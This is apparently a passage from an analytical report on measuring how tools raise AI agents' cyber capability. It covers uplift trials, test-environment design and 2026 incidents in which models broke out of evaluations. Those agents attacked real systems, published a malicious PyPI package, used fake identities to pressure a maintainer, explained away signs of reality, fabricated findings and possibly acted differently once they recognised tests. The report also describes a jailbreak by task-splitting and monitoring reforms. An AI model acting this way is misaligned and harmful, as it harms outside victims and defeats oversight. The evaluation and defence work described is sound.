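So few people completed the core tasks that the trial could not rule out a substantial effect in either direction. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two groups' completion rates was 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

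The smaller steps are more informative. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and it completed the cell culture task about six days sooner. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe in writing.

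Wrong choices of materials and methods were an obstacle, as well as lack of manual skill. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) re-examined one task that began with choosing the right DNA pieces from a collection. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, the original analysis counted 56 as having chosen correctly, but only 12 finished the task, which made laboratory technique look like the main barrier. The participants' notebooks showed that many had requested both right and wrong pieces, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right pieces and a suitable method in their final attempt.

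At least 31 of the 60 therefore went wrong at a stage they could have completed on a computer. Of the 29 who planned correctly, 12 (41%) succeeded and 17 failed. If all 60 had planned correctly and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, since the people who planned well may also have been better in the laboratory.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, so a new trial might find more uplift even without extra tools. Software that checks DNA sequences could prevent some of these mistakes. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate what novices could do with such tools or with automated laboratory equipment.

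## Internet access, realism and safety in the test environment

A criminal can let an agent download hacking software, read about an unfamiliar flaw and open accounts under false names. An evaluator who prevents this may underestimate the agent, but one who allows it puts other people at risk, because the agent may attack someone else's network while trying to break into the test network. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* argues that realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access because real attackers rely on the internet. The company makes this argument while explaining how one of its own test environments led models to attack a real website.

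### Four kinds of test environment

| Environment | What it can measure | What it distorts | Danger to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated tools | Whether an agent chooses harmful actions, and in what order | An imitation may accept a command that would fail in reality, or reject one that would work | None |
| Sealed sandbox (isolated machines with real software) | How well an agent uses the software provided | The agent can't fetch a missing tool or look anything up | Low, unless the seal has a hole |
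| Filtered internet | Ability with a chosen set of sites | The result depends on which sites the evaluator allows | Moderate, if the agent can post to an allowed site |
| Open internet | Ability with everything an attacker could reach | The agent may find the answers, and the web changes between runs | High |

Simulated tools are better for measuring compliance than ability. In AgentHarm they return fixed results, while in other tests a second language model generates the results as the agent works. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test of the second kind, in which a model Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat attacked fictional companies. The test was a safe way to find out what the model would try, but it is weak evidence of whether the attacks would have worked, because the second model only predicts what a real server would do.

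A sealed sandbox runs real software, so an exploit either works or doesn't. The evaluator can install tools in advance but has to guess which ones the agent will need. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes such offline environments, which the company now uses to train and evaluate its strongest models. An agent in a sandbox may still detect that it is in a test. In April 2026, AISI reported that one had worked out the institute's name and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research.

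Filtering internet access with a list of allowed sites isn't enough, because many sites that supply software also accept uploads from the public. Two of them, GitHub and the Python package library PyPI, appear in the incidents below. A filter therefore also has to distinguish between reading from a site and writing to it.

### AISI's July 2026 incident

AISI's *Incident Report* describes an exercise that compared a new cyber range with an existing one. The agents had access to the open internet, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, including some against real people and organisations.

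| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. The behaviour began on 25 July. On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic, and staff stopped every run within an hour.

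Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone, but their instructions also didn't prohibit using the open internet or social engineering, which means manipulating people to gain access. AISI says it had not previously been clear that models with alignment training needed such prohibitions.

The ranges had an intended solution that didn't involve outsiders. Errors in some prompts led agents to believe, wrongly, that they could not solve the task without exceeding its scope. These errors don't fully explain why agents went outside the range, because in some runs they did so even though they had the instructions they needed.

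The agents had internet access throughout the exercise, so the results can't show how much it helped or whether they could have succeeded without it. AISI provided access so that the agents could download tools for the task. A version without internet access would have needed those tools installed beforehand.

Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, was surprised that AISI had used no network sandboxing and found it "entirely unsurprising" that the agents attacked real targets. AISI accepts part of this criticism. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

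### Tests that were meant to be offline

At Anthropic, the agents had internet access that nobody had intended. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs, which found six in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. A further search found a seventh. Irregular had built all the exercises, which were capture-the-flag challenges, and a misconfiguration had left them connected. The seven runs make up four incidents:

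- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI. It was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it.
- An unreleased research model could not reach its target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one. It stopped when it concluded that the system was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

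The prompts falsely told the models that they had no internet access, and set no limits on where to look for the hidden string. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September, it had changed its mind, concluding that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real and had been reckless in pursuing the task. When researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original record and added clearer signs that its surroundings were real, it mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

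Other companies had similar incidents. OpenAI's models escaped a sealed environment through a previously unknown flaw and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Irregular says its scenario with the real company's name affected a few of its customers.

Such events are easy to miss. According to Irregular, they occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, someone who read 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts in full would have about a 10% chance of seeing one.

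Newer models behaved better in Anthropic's simulations of these situations. In one exercise, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But in a replay of the PyPI incident, the two newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they notice the test. Simulations alone can't easily settle this, since a model that recognises them may act differently outside them.

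### The reforms, and what restricted access does to the score

AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after the incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, announced that most evaluation work could resume. The institute had tightened controls on internet access, begun monitoring runs in real time, and reassessed how it designs its tests. Under the plans in its incident report, staff must justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default, monitors can flag or block actions during a run, and extra checks confirm that each test can be solved in the intended way.

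Outside experts made similar recommendations. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that every test should be monitored and that whoever monitors it should be able to stop the run. The centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told Infosecurity Magazine in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that detection after the fact is not enough. Australian government guidance from November, *Securing AI testing environments*, also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

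Anthropic now asks outside testers to run cyber evaluations in sealed environments by default and to first have the model test the sandbox for weaknesses under close supervision. It also wants prompts to state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment, which may be false.

Restricting access can raise or lower a score, as the TU Delft experiment showed. An agent that needs a program it can't download will fail, but one with fewer options may waste less time. A score may also drop partly because the restriction prevented cheating. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

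Evaluators can use the logs to put a rough upper limit on how much the lack of internet access lowered the success rate. In an invented example, an agent in a sealed sandbox succeeds in 40 of 100 runs, and in 12 of the 60 failures it tries to download something relevant and can't. If access would have turned all 12 into successes and changed nothing else, the success rate would have been 52%, so the restriction lowered it by at most 12 percentage points. This limit would be too low if the agent never attempted downloads that would have helped, which may happen when it has been told to stay offline.

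Some of the loss is deliberate. With internet access, an agent can write to strangers under false names, which a criminal might find useful. Evaluators should forbid this, but doing so leaves that part of the tool effect out of the result. They can still study it with simulated people or consenting participants, as the fraud researchers did.

### Faults that bias the tool effect

| Fault | How it shows in the logs | Effect on success rates | Effect on the measured tool effect |
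|---|---|---|---|
| Broken or missing software | Sensible commands return the same error, or the agent keeps reinstalling a program | Too low | Usually too small |
| Accidental head start | The agent reaches a protected machine without the step that should come first | Too high | Either direction |
| Progress left by an earlier run | The agent finds files or accounts it didn't create, and later runs do better | Too high in later runs | Too large if the runs with the tool come second, too small if they come first |
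| No active defenders | Many conspicuous actions get no response | Usually too high | Either direction |

Broken software in the test environment can make the measured effect of tools smaller than the true one. If a model's true success rates are 60% with a command line and 10% without, and broken software ruins a fifth of the runs in both conditions, the measured rates will be 48% and 8%. The measured tool effect is then 40 points instead of 50, or 38 if the fault affects only the runs with the command line. The joint testing exercise had many such faults, and Anthropic found problems of various kinds in over 10% of its training environments when it checked them in spring 2026. An unreachable target also distorts the measurement, because the scorer records a failure that the model didn't cause.

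Discarding the faulty runs can introduce a new bias. For example, if 40 of 100 runs succeed and environment errors appear in 30 runs, including 10 of the successful ones, an evaluator who looks for errors only among the failures will discard 20 runs and report 40 out of 80, or 50%. Discarding all 30 gives 30 out of 70, or 43%. Repairing the environment and repeating every run is better than either.

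A head start, like the one from the misconfigured router on Zero Energy, may hide the tool's benefit by creating a ceiling effect. It can also exaggerate the benefit if only the model with the tool can use the shortcut. Comparing each successful run with the intended sequence of steps will usually reveal the shortcut, though a skipped step may also mean that the agent found a legitimate route nobody had planned.

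RAND saw one model benefit from another's progress on the same target. Resetting the machines between runs would normally prevent this, but it doesn't when agents have internet access. During AISI's July exercise, an agent left public messages on GitHub with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. In the OpenAI incident, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated shared their work on a message board.

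Shared progress also makes the results less certain than they look, because the runs are no longer independent. If n runs fall into groups of m, and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent runs. With 100 runs in groups of ten and a correlation of 0.3, that is only 27. For the same reason, the 9 in 43 runs in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions are a poor guide to how often it would do so elsewhere. Running the two conditions in random order at least stops one of them from getting all the benefit of earlier work.

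### When nobody is looking for the intruder

Most cyber ranges have no active defenders, which probably makes measured success rates too high. The measured effect of tool access may also be too high, depending on how noticeable the tool would make the agent to defenders.

Suppose a toolkit raises the success rate on an undefended range from 60% to 90%. Suppose also that on a defended range, each conspicuous action has a 2% chance of ending the attack. The chance that the attack survives k such actions is 0.98^k, which is about 90% for five actions and 36% for fifty.

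| Conspicuous actions | Success without the toolkit | Success with the toolkit | Tool effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any number, no defenders | 60% | 90% | +30 points |
| 50 without the toolkit, 5 with it | 22% | 81% | +59 points |
| 5 without the toolkit, 50 with it | 54% | 33% | −21 points |

Against active defenders, a toolkit that triggers few alerts would raise the success rate by about twice as much as the undefended test suggests, and one that triggers many would lower it. Real agents might also learn to trigger fewer alerts once defenders started blocking them. Evaluators who can't provide defenders can at least run ordinary detection software, count the alerts in each condition, and publish the counts with the success rates.

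The 2026 incidents offer some accidental and mixed evidence about real defenders. A maintainer rejected the malicious code in AISI's case, and PyPI's security systems removed Mythos 5's package. However, the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions. Irregular says the real website in its scenario lacked several common protections. For such poorly protected targets, a range without defenders may be more realistic than it seems.

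### What to disclose

Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests reading AI safety evaluations like any other scientific experiment, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims that supports. To answer those questions about a tool effect, a reader needs to know:

- what the agent could reach on the network, what it could change there, and whether anyone checked this before the runs
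- the exact wording of the limits in the prompt, and whether it was true
- the software installed, the harness, the token budget and which safeguards were off
- whether someone had solved each task by the intended route, in the same environment
- how the evaluators reset machines and accounts, and in what order they ran the conditions
- whether any person or program was defending the network, and how many alerts the agent caused
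- which faults turned up, how many runs the evaluators excluded from each condition, and the results with and without those runs.

Ideally the evaluator would also publish the full logs, since someone else may interpret them differently, as Anthropic itself did when it reread its own. But publishing them would sometimes expose a victim or a working attack. Anthropic released a redacted transcript of the PyPI incident, withheld the others to protect the organisations affected, and gave METR access to the transcripts for an independent investigation.

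## What recorded misuse shows about tools

Laboratory tests can measure how much a tool helps an agent, but not whether criminals use such tools or what they use them for. AI companies' reports on the accounts they ban show that attackers do connect models to tools, and at which stages of an attack. But the reports include no comparable cases without tools, and they cover only misuse that someone noticed.

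### The November 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. In mid-September 2025, the company detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code to try to break into roughly 30 companies and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions.

The operators connected Claude Code to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking models to other software. This let the model run commands on machines set up for hacking, control a browser, analyse code and check whether an exploit had worked. The hacking programs were mostly ordinary open-source ones, such as network scanners and password crackers. The group's own software mainly connected these programs, split each attack into small tasks and tracked progress.

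People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as launching an exploit or using stolen passwords. In one example, the model took one to four hours to find a flaw, write an exploit and use it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The operators got the model to comply by claiming to work for legitimate security firms and giving it small tasks that each looked harmless on their own.

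The model often overstated its findings and occasionally invented them. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check its results.

Outsiders can't check much of this account. The report omits the server addresses, file signatures and other technical indicators that security researchers normally publish, so other companies can't search their own networks for the same intruders. Anthropic says it inferred the model's share of the work from the pace, volume and pattern of requests, but does not show the calculation. MITRE, a non-profit that maintains a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, has an entry for the campaign that follows Anthropic's account without independent confirmation.

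Even if the 80% to 90% figure is right, it describes only who did the work. It is not a measure of the tools' effect, because it doesn't show what the group would have achieved without the model or its tools. A state-sponsored group could presumably have broken into some of these targets by hand with the same free software. If it would have broken into the same few targets that way, the model and its tools saved labour but did not raise its success rate.

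The labour saving could still be large. If people do only 10% of the work, the same staff could in principle run ten times as many operations. That multiple is probably too high, because some of the model's work was wasted and a human team would not have done it. If half of the model's 90% was wasted, a fully human operation would have taken 55% as much work, so the same staff could run 5.5 times as many operations with the model.

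### 832 banned accounts

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 of the accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They included only accounts with enough detail to classify. They summarised what each account had done and matched the activities to MITRE's catalogue, which gave 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques.

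The researchers also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 that combines the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution to the requested harm, and the actual or potential impact. They added these parts instead of multiplying them so that an account with no known victim would still register as a risk. A high score therefore indicates a worrying account but doesn't show that its attacks succeeded.

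The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. If each half had the same number of accounts, the 95% interval for the rise would be about 16 to 29 percentage points, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance.

Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. In principle, it could explain the whole rise. Suppose that in each half there were really 1,000 low-risk attackers and 500 riskier ones:

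| | Low-risk attackers caught | Riskier attackers caught | Riskier share of those caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 200 (20%) | 100 (20%) | 33% |
| Second half | 200 (20%) | 250 (50%) | 56% |

In this invented case, the attackers' behaviour has not changed at all.

The researchers also point to changes in what the attackers did. Searching for valid accounts inside a victim's network became 8.9% more common and automated data theft 6.2% more common, while phishing fell by 8.6%. These changes could reflect a real shift towards live operations or better detection of them. Anthropic also released stronger models during the year, so even a real shift may not be due to tools.

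### What the 832 accounts say about tools

Four-fifths of the attackers misused Claude Code, which gives the model a command line. The most common activity was writing malware, which 67% of the attackers did, while only 6.5% used the model to move between machines on a victim's network. Many of them evidently used the agent to write code rather than to carry out the intrusion itself.

Among banned accounts, attackers who used only the chat interface, only the API (which connects the model to a customer's own software) or only coding agents had statistically indistinguishable risk scores. This doesn't show that tools make no difference, because the data include only people who had done something serious enough to be banned. Suppose 1,000 malicious people use a chatbot and 1,000 use an agent, and that 5% of the first group and 20% of the second do serious harm. A company that bans only those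 who do serious harm will ban 50 chatbot users and 200 agent users. The average risk score could be the same in both groups of banned accounts, even though using an agent quadrupled the number of people who did serious harm.

The interface is also a poor measure of the tools, because API users can connect whatever they like and two people using Claude Code can give it very different software. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) argues that the harness an attacker builds is a more lasting sign of danger than the interface or the number of techniques. Its main example is the espionage campaign, which scored the maximum of 100 despite using 30 techniques, a number similar to that of many medium-risk attackers. The harness may well explain the score, but the score also counts the attacker's profile and the impact, and this attacker was a state-sponsored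 group that had broken into government systems.

### When the model advised and when it acted

In many recorded cases, the model only produced material for people to use. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes fraud networks, probably operating from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, that used ChatGPT for scripts, impersonation and translation. In OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), operators asked for comments, cartoons and some code to automate logins. The comments and cartoons then appeared on X under probably fake accounts, and most drew little or no response. OpenAI's latest threat report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026), also covers influence operations, one Russian and one Iranian.

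A model without tools may still be part of an operation that uses many. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers typically combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use several models. In such cases a person connects the programs by copying text from one to another.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 and gives more detail about the connections:

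| Case | How the attacker used the model | What the model did | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian malware developer | Free chat accounts | Helped write and test spying software | Ran any live operations |
| Russian espionage group | Claude Code with custom skills | Ran commands on victims' systems, took data, and rebuilt malware that security products had detected | Made the targeting decisions and refined the workflows |
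| Russian-speaking extortionist | An open-source attack harness | Looked for and exploited flaws in websites without supervision | Set the scope and demanded payment |
| Chinese dating-app studio | The chat function of its apps | Held conversations in the names of invented people | Made video calls and followed users on social media |

In most of the computer attacks in the report, the model took actions itself, but Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable and new. Judging by the 832 accounts, the proportion among all misuse could be much lower. Anthropic also treats autonomy and harm separately, because a person directed every step in several of the most serious intrusions.

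The laboratory results on attack toolkits came from networks with known flaws, which leaves some doubt about whether they apply to real attacks. The recorded cases reduce that doubt. Real attackers also relied mainly on familiar weaknesses, such as stolen passwords and devices without security updates, so a toolkit does not need secret exploits to be useful outside a laboratory. Exceptions included a hacktivist who exploited a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software. Several attackers used public attack harnesses, such as PentAGI, or software derived from them.

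### The dating apps

The dating-app studio is the clearest fraud case. It ran more than 20 apps and advertised their profiles as fully human, but about three-quarters were AI personas. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude sent about 2.36 million messages as more than 4,700 personas to at least 25,000 people. Users got a limited number of messages and matches, and paid for more.

The studio used several tools and models alongside Claude. Its software faked likes and profile visits, showed recorded clips when none of the staff could appear live, and tracked users who were growing suspicious. A smaller model suggested replies for the paid workers who played the real people, and another edited the profile pictures. The apps collected the money, so Claude never needed access to a payment tool.

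Claude sent about 169,000 messages a day, which would take roughly 350 people each writing one message a minute for eight hours. This rough estimate of the labour saved doesn't measure how much more money the studio made, because without Claude it might have run a smaller fraud with fewer workers, and Anthropic gives no figure for users' losses. The studio's records could show whether users spent more when they talked to a persona or to a paid worker, since both appeared in the same feed. That would still compare an agent with a person, as the week-long messaging trial did, rather than a model with and without its tools.

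### Google and Microsoft

The May 2026 edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on misuse of Google's Gemini models and on break-ins investigated by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Because Mandiant starts from the victim, it can find attacks that used any company's model, including some that a developer monitoring only its own models would miss. However, the traces left on a victim's machines may not show whether the attacker used a model.

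In February 2026, Google said attackers were only beginning to show interest in building agents. It also reported that Xanthorox, a criminal service that claimed to have its own model, actually used jailbroken commercial models together with open-source MCP software. By November, Google had subtitled its tracker "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold".

In one of Anthropic's cases, a Russian espionage group took over hotel Wi-Fi systems to redirect guests to malware. Anthropic says Microsoft published a report in July 2026 on the same method, which Microsoft called CaptiveCrunch. Such a report makes it more credible that the attacks happened, but only someone with access to the group's conversations with Claude can see how much of the work Claude did.

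### Why the records don't give an effect size

Estimating a tool's effect from real cases requires knowing how many similar attackers tried with and without the tool, and how many in each group succeeded. Anthropic's September 2026 report defines uplift as the extra harm done with AI compared with harm done without it. For the computer attacks, however, the report bases this comparison largely on the judgement of experienced investigators, who may be right that such campaigns used to need whole teams but have not measured it.

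Counts of cases can't replace the missing comparison, partly because using tools can make misuse easier to detect. The espionage campaign sent thousands of requests, at times several per second, and its sustained activity eventually exposed it. If a company catches 40% of harmful agents but only 10% of harmful chatbot users, it will count four times as many agents even when the two groups are the same size.

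Growth in ordinary use also raises the counts. If a company finds 400 malicious accounts among 10 million users one year and 800 among 30 million the next, the number has doubled but the rate has fallen by a third, from 40 per million to about 27. Incident databases add another problem, because they may count reports as well as events. OECD's *AI-Driven Cyberattacks Escalate, Lowering Barriers for Hackers* (2026) is an entry for the 832-account analysis itself. Its AI-generated summary links the misuse to major cryptocurrency hacks, which Anthropic's descriptions of the analysis don't mention.

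The companies also have an interest in how people understand these cases. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), which announced the November findings, also promotes a Google security product. In its account of the espionage campaign, Anthropic argues that the abilities the attackers misused also make Claude crucial for defence. A dramatic case can make a model look powerful, but it also shows that the company's safeguards failed, so the direction of any bias is not obvious.

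Companies can also describe similar evidence differently because they apply different standards. A month before Anthropic called its espionage case unprecedented, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported no evidence that its models had given attackers new offensive capabilities. The two statements are compatible because OpenAI was asking whether attackers could do anything new, while Anthropic was mainly describing how much familiar work the model did for them.

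The largest gap in the record is probably misuse of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a company watching. OpenAI reports that China's strategy for covert online operations favours locally run Chinese open-weight models. Anthropic found a consultant who had used Claude to help build a mass surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service. The finished system ran on local models, so banning the consultant's account did not stop it. Stolen access hides other cases. One hacktivist worked for a month through other customers' API keys, which made the activity look like those customers' own.

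These missing cases could bias an estimate in either direction. Company records would understate what tools add if attackers who can run their own models are also better at building harnesses, and overstate it if those attackers accept weaker models that use tools badly.

A company could better estimate the size of a tool's effect by counting the same attackers' victims per week before and after they connected it. The company would still have to account for why they added the tool. An attacker who has just found an easy group of targets may be more likely to add one, and would have had more victims even without it.

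## From a measured effect to a judgement of risk

Suppose careful tests show that a tool doubles a model's success rate at some kind of attack. The harm in the world could double, rise tenfold or stay the same, because the success rate is only one of the things that determine it. Risk analysts often break the annual harm from one type of attack into four factors:

annual harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

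In an invented example, 200 criminals each make 50 attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $20,000. That comes to 500 successes and $10 million a year. A tool that doubles the chance of success raises the total to $20 million if nothing else changes. But the tool may also attract another 100 criminals and let all 300 make 100 attempts a year each. The total is then $60 million, six times the original, although the measured effect was only a doubling of the success rate. If defenders respond by stopping half of the attacks that would have succeeded, the total falls to $30 million.

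| Question | How a tool can change the answer | Where to look for evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Who would use it? | People who lacked the skill can now try | Human uplift trials, records of misuse |
| Which stage limits them? | It may help with that stage or with a different one | Tests of each stage, investigations of past attacks |
| How often would they try? | Attempts become cheaper or run in parallel | Cost per success, counts of attacks |
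| What do defenders do? | It may set off alarms, avoid them, or help the defenders too | Tests with active defenders |
| How large is the harm? | Attackers can reach richer or better-protected victims | Victim surveys, costs of past breaches |

### The stage that limits an attack

Most of the tests described so far measure success at a whole task or at one part of an attack. How much a better part helps depends on the other parts. This invented attack has four stages, all of which must succeed:

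| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 13% |
| Tool that helps with stage 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 39% |
| Tool that perfects stage 1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 14% |

Raising the third stage's chance of success from 0.2 to 0.6 triples the overall chance. Making the first stage certain to succeed raises it by only about a tenth of its value, even though a test of that stage alone would show a perfect score. Even if the better tool made the third stage certain to succeed, the attack would still fail 35% of the time because of the other three stages.

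Multiplying the four numbers assumes that the stages are independent, so that success at one doesn't change the chance of success at the next. This is often untrue of real targets, since a badly run network tends to be weak at every stage. Suppose half of all targets are weak and half are strong, and each of two stages works 90% of the time against weak targets and 10% against strong ones. Each stage works 50% of the time on average, so multiplying gives 25%. The true figure is 41%, because most attacks that get through the first stage are against weak targets, where the second stage is also likely to work. An analyst can avoid the error by estimating each stage's chance of success given that the earlier stages have succeeded.

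Some stages of an attack can also be completed in more than one way. If phishing works 60% of the time and exploiting a software flaw works 50% of the time, an attacker who can try both gets in 80% of the time, assuming the two are independent. A tool that raises the success rate of phishing from 60% to 80% raises the overall chance of getting in only from 80% to 90%.

### Cost per success

The cost of an attack affects how often people try it. If an attempt costs $10 and succeeds 5% of the time, each success costs $200 on average ($10 ÷ 0.05). A tool that raises the cost of an attempt to $15 and the success rate to 50% reduces the cost per success to $30.

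For a criminal who takes $100 from each victim, the tool turns a loss of $100 per success into a profit of $70. The number of attempts could rise from almost none to as many as the criminal can manage. If each success brought in $10,000, the crime would have been profitable without the tool, and the tool might change the number of attempts much less.

Expenses that the test leaves out can make the saving less important. If the criminal also has to spend $1,000 laundering the proceeds of each success, the full cost falls from $1,200 to $1,030, a drop of 14% instead of 85%.

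Some developers include cost or time in their definitions of a dangerous model. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), the AI company Magic set its cyber threshold at a tenfold reduction in the cost of attacks. OpenAI's 2023 draft framework proposed a threshold of more than doubling productivity on key hacking tasks, but the company later removed that threshold. The tool in the example reduces the cost per success by a factor of 6.7, so it would not meet Magic's threshold, even though it could make an unprofitable crime profitable.

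### Where real attacks cost the most

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind looked for the expensive phases of real attacks. They asked ten of Google's offensive security experts to estimate what each phase of 13 major attacks, including the Equifax breach, would take to repeat without AI. The estimates covered direct expenses and the days of work for a Google specialist of median skill. The researchers priced the work at $500,000 a year and called a phase a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the total cost.

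| Phase | Attacks where it was a bottleneck | Average share of resources |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation (preparing the malware or exploit) | 9 | 36% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19% |
| Actions on objectives, such as taking data | 5 | 18% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 10% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6% |
| Installation | 2 | 3% |

These shares limit how much a tool can save. Making installation free would cut the cost of a typical attack by about 3%, while halving the cost of weaponisation would cut it by about 18%.

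The figures come from very few expert estimates. Two experts estimated the costs of seven of the attacks. For each of the other six, only one expert made the estimate and a second commented on it. A Google specialist's costs are also a poor guide to a novice's, since a novice may be unable to complete some phases at all.

The analysis also needs evidence of how much time or money AI saves an attacker in each phase, which is harder to get. Rodriguez and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old model, on 50 security challenges related to the bottlenecks, and it solved 11. Someone still has to judge how much a model with that score would save an attacker.

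### When attackers don't use what works

A tool that works well may still attract few criminals. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) argues that attackers adopt a technology if it cuts their costs, lets them run larger operations, needs little expertise or helps them evade defences. The harm then depends on who the attackers are, whether the technology makes new kinds of attack possible, and how many more people can carry out an attack.

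Their main example is phishing. The FBI saw no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, although ChatGPT, released in November 2022, had made fluent emails easy to write. An industry group's count of phishing fell suddenly after March 2023, which the group attributed to the closure of a service that gave away web domains. This suggests that writing emails was not what limited phishing. Some scammers may prefer clumsy emails, because the people who answer them are the easiest to cheat. Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge that attackers may instead have been slow to adopt the models, which would fit the same figures.

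Lukošiūtė and Swanda, both at Cisco, also asked three chatbots 100 technical questions that a hacker might have. The chatbots complied with 90% to 99% of the requests and answered 33% to 55% correctly. The researchers still rated the risk as moderate, because answers to questions didn't make much larger operations possible or let a complete novice carry out an attack. That judgement was reasonable for chatbots in early 2025, but it doesn't apply to current agents, which can run an attack themselves and need much less expertise from the user.

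This approach requires evidence about what attackers actually use, and security companies own much of it. It also has no formula for combining the factors, so the final rating depends on judgement. Lukošiūtė and Swanda discuss the objection that nobody can reliably predict which abilities will become dangerous, which is a reason to test broadly even when the current risk looks low.

### Models that put a number on the risk

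SaferAI, a research organisation, has tried to estimate all four factors. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine types of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Their method has four main steps:

1. Estimate each factor for a world without useful AI, using historical data and an expert's review.
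2. Split the chance of success into steps, with the chance of each depending on success at the one before.
3. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve a particular benchmark task.
4. Turn the experts' best guesses and ranges into probability distributions, then draw many random values from them to get a range for the annual loss.

Most of the guesswork is in the third step, because no data connect a benchmark score to quantities such as the number of ransomware gangs. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts. Nine took part, and they covered only ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight types of attack, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts.

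Both the human and the simulated experts gave estimates for the ransomware case. Their probabilities were close, but the simulated experts' figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when the factors are multiplied, so the two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.

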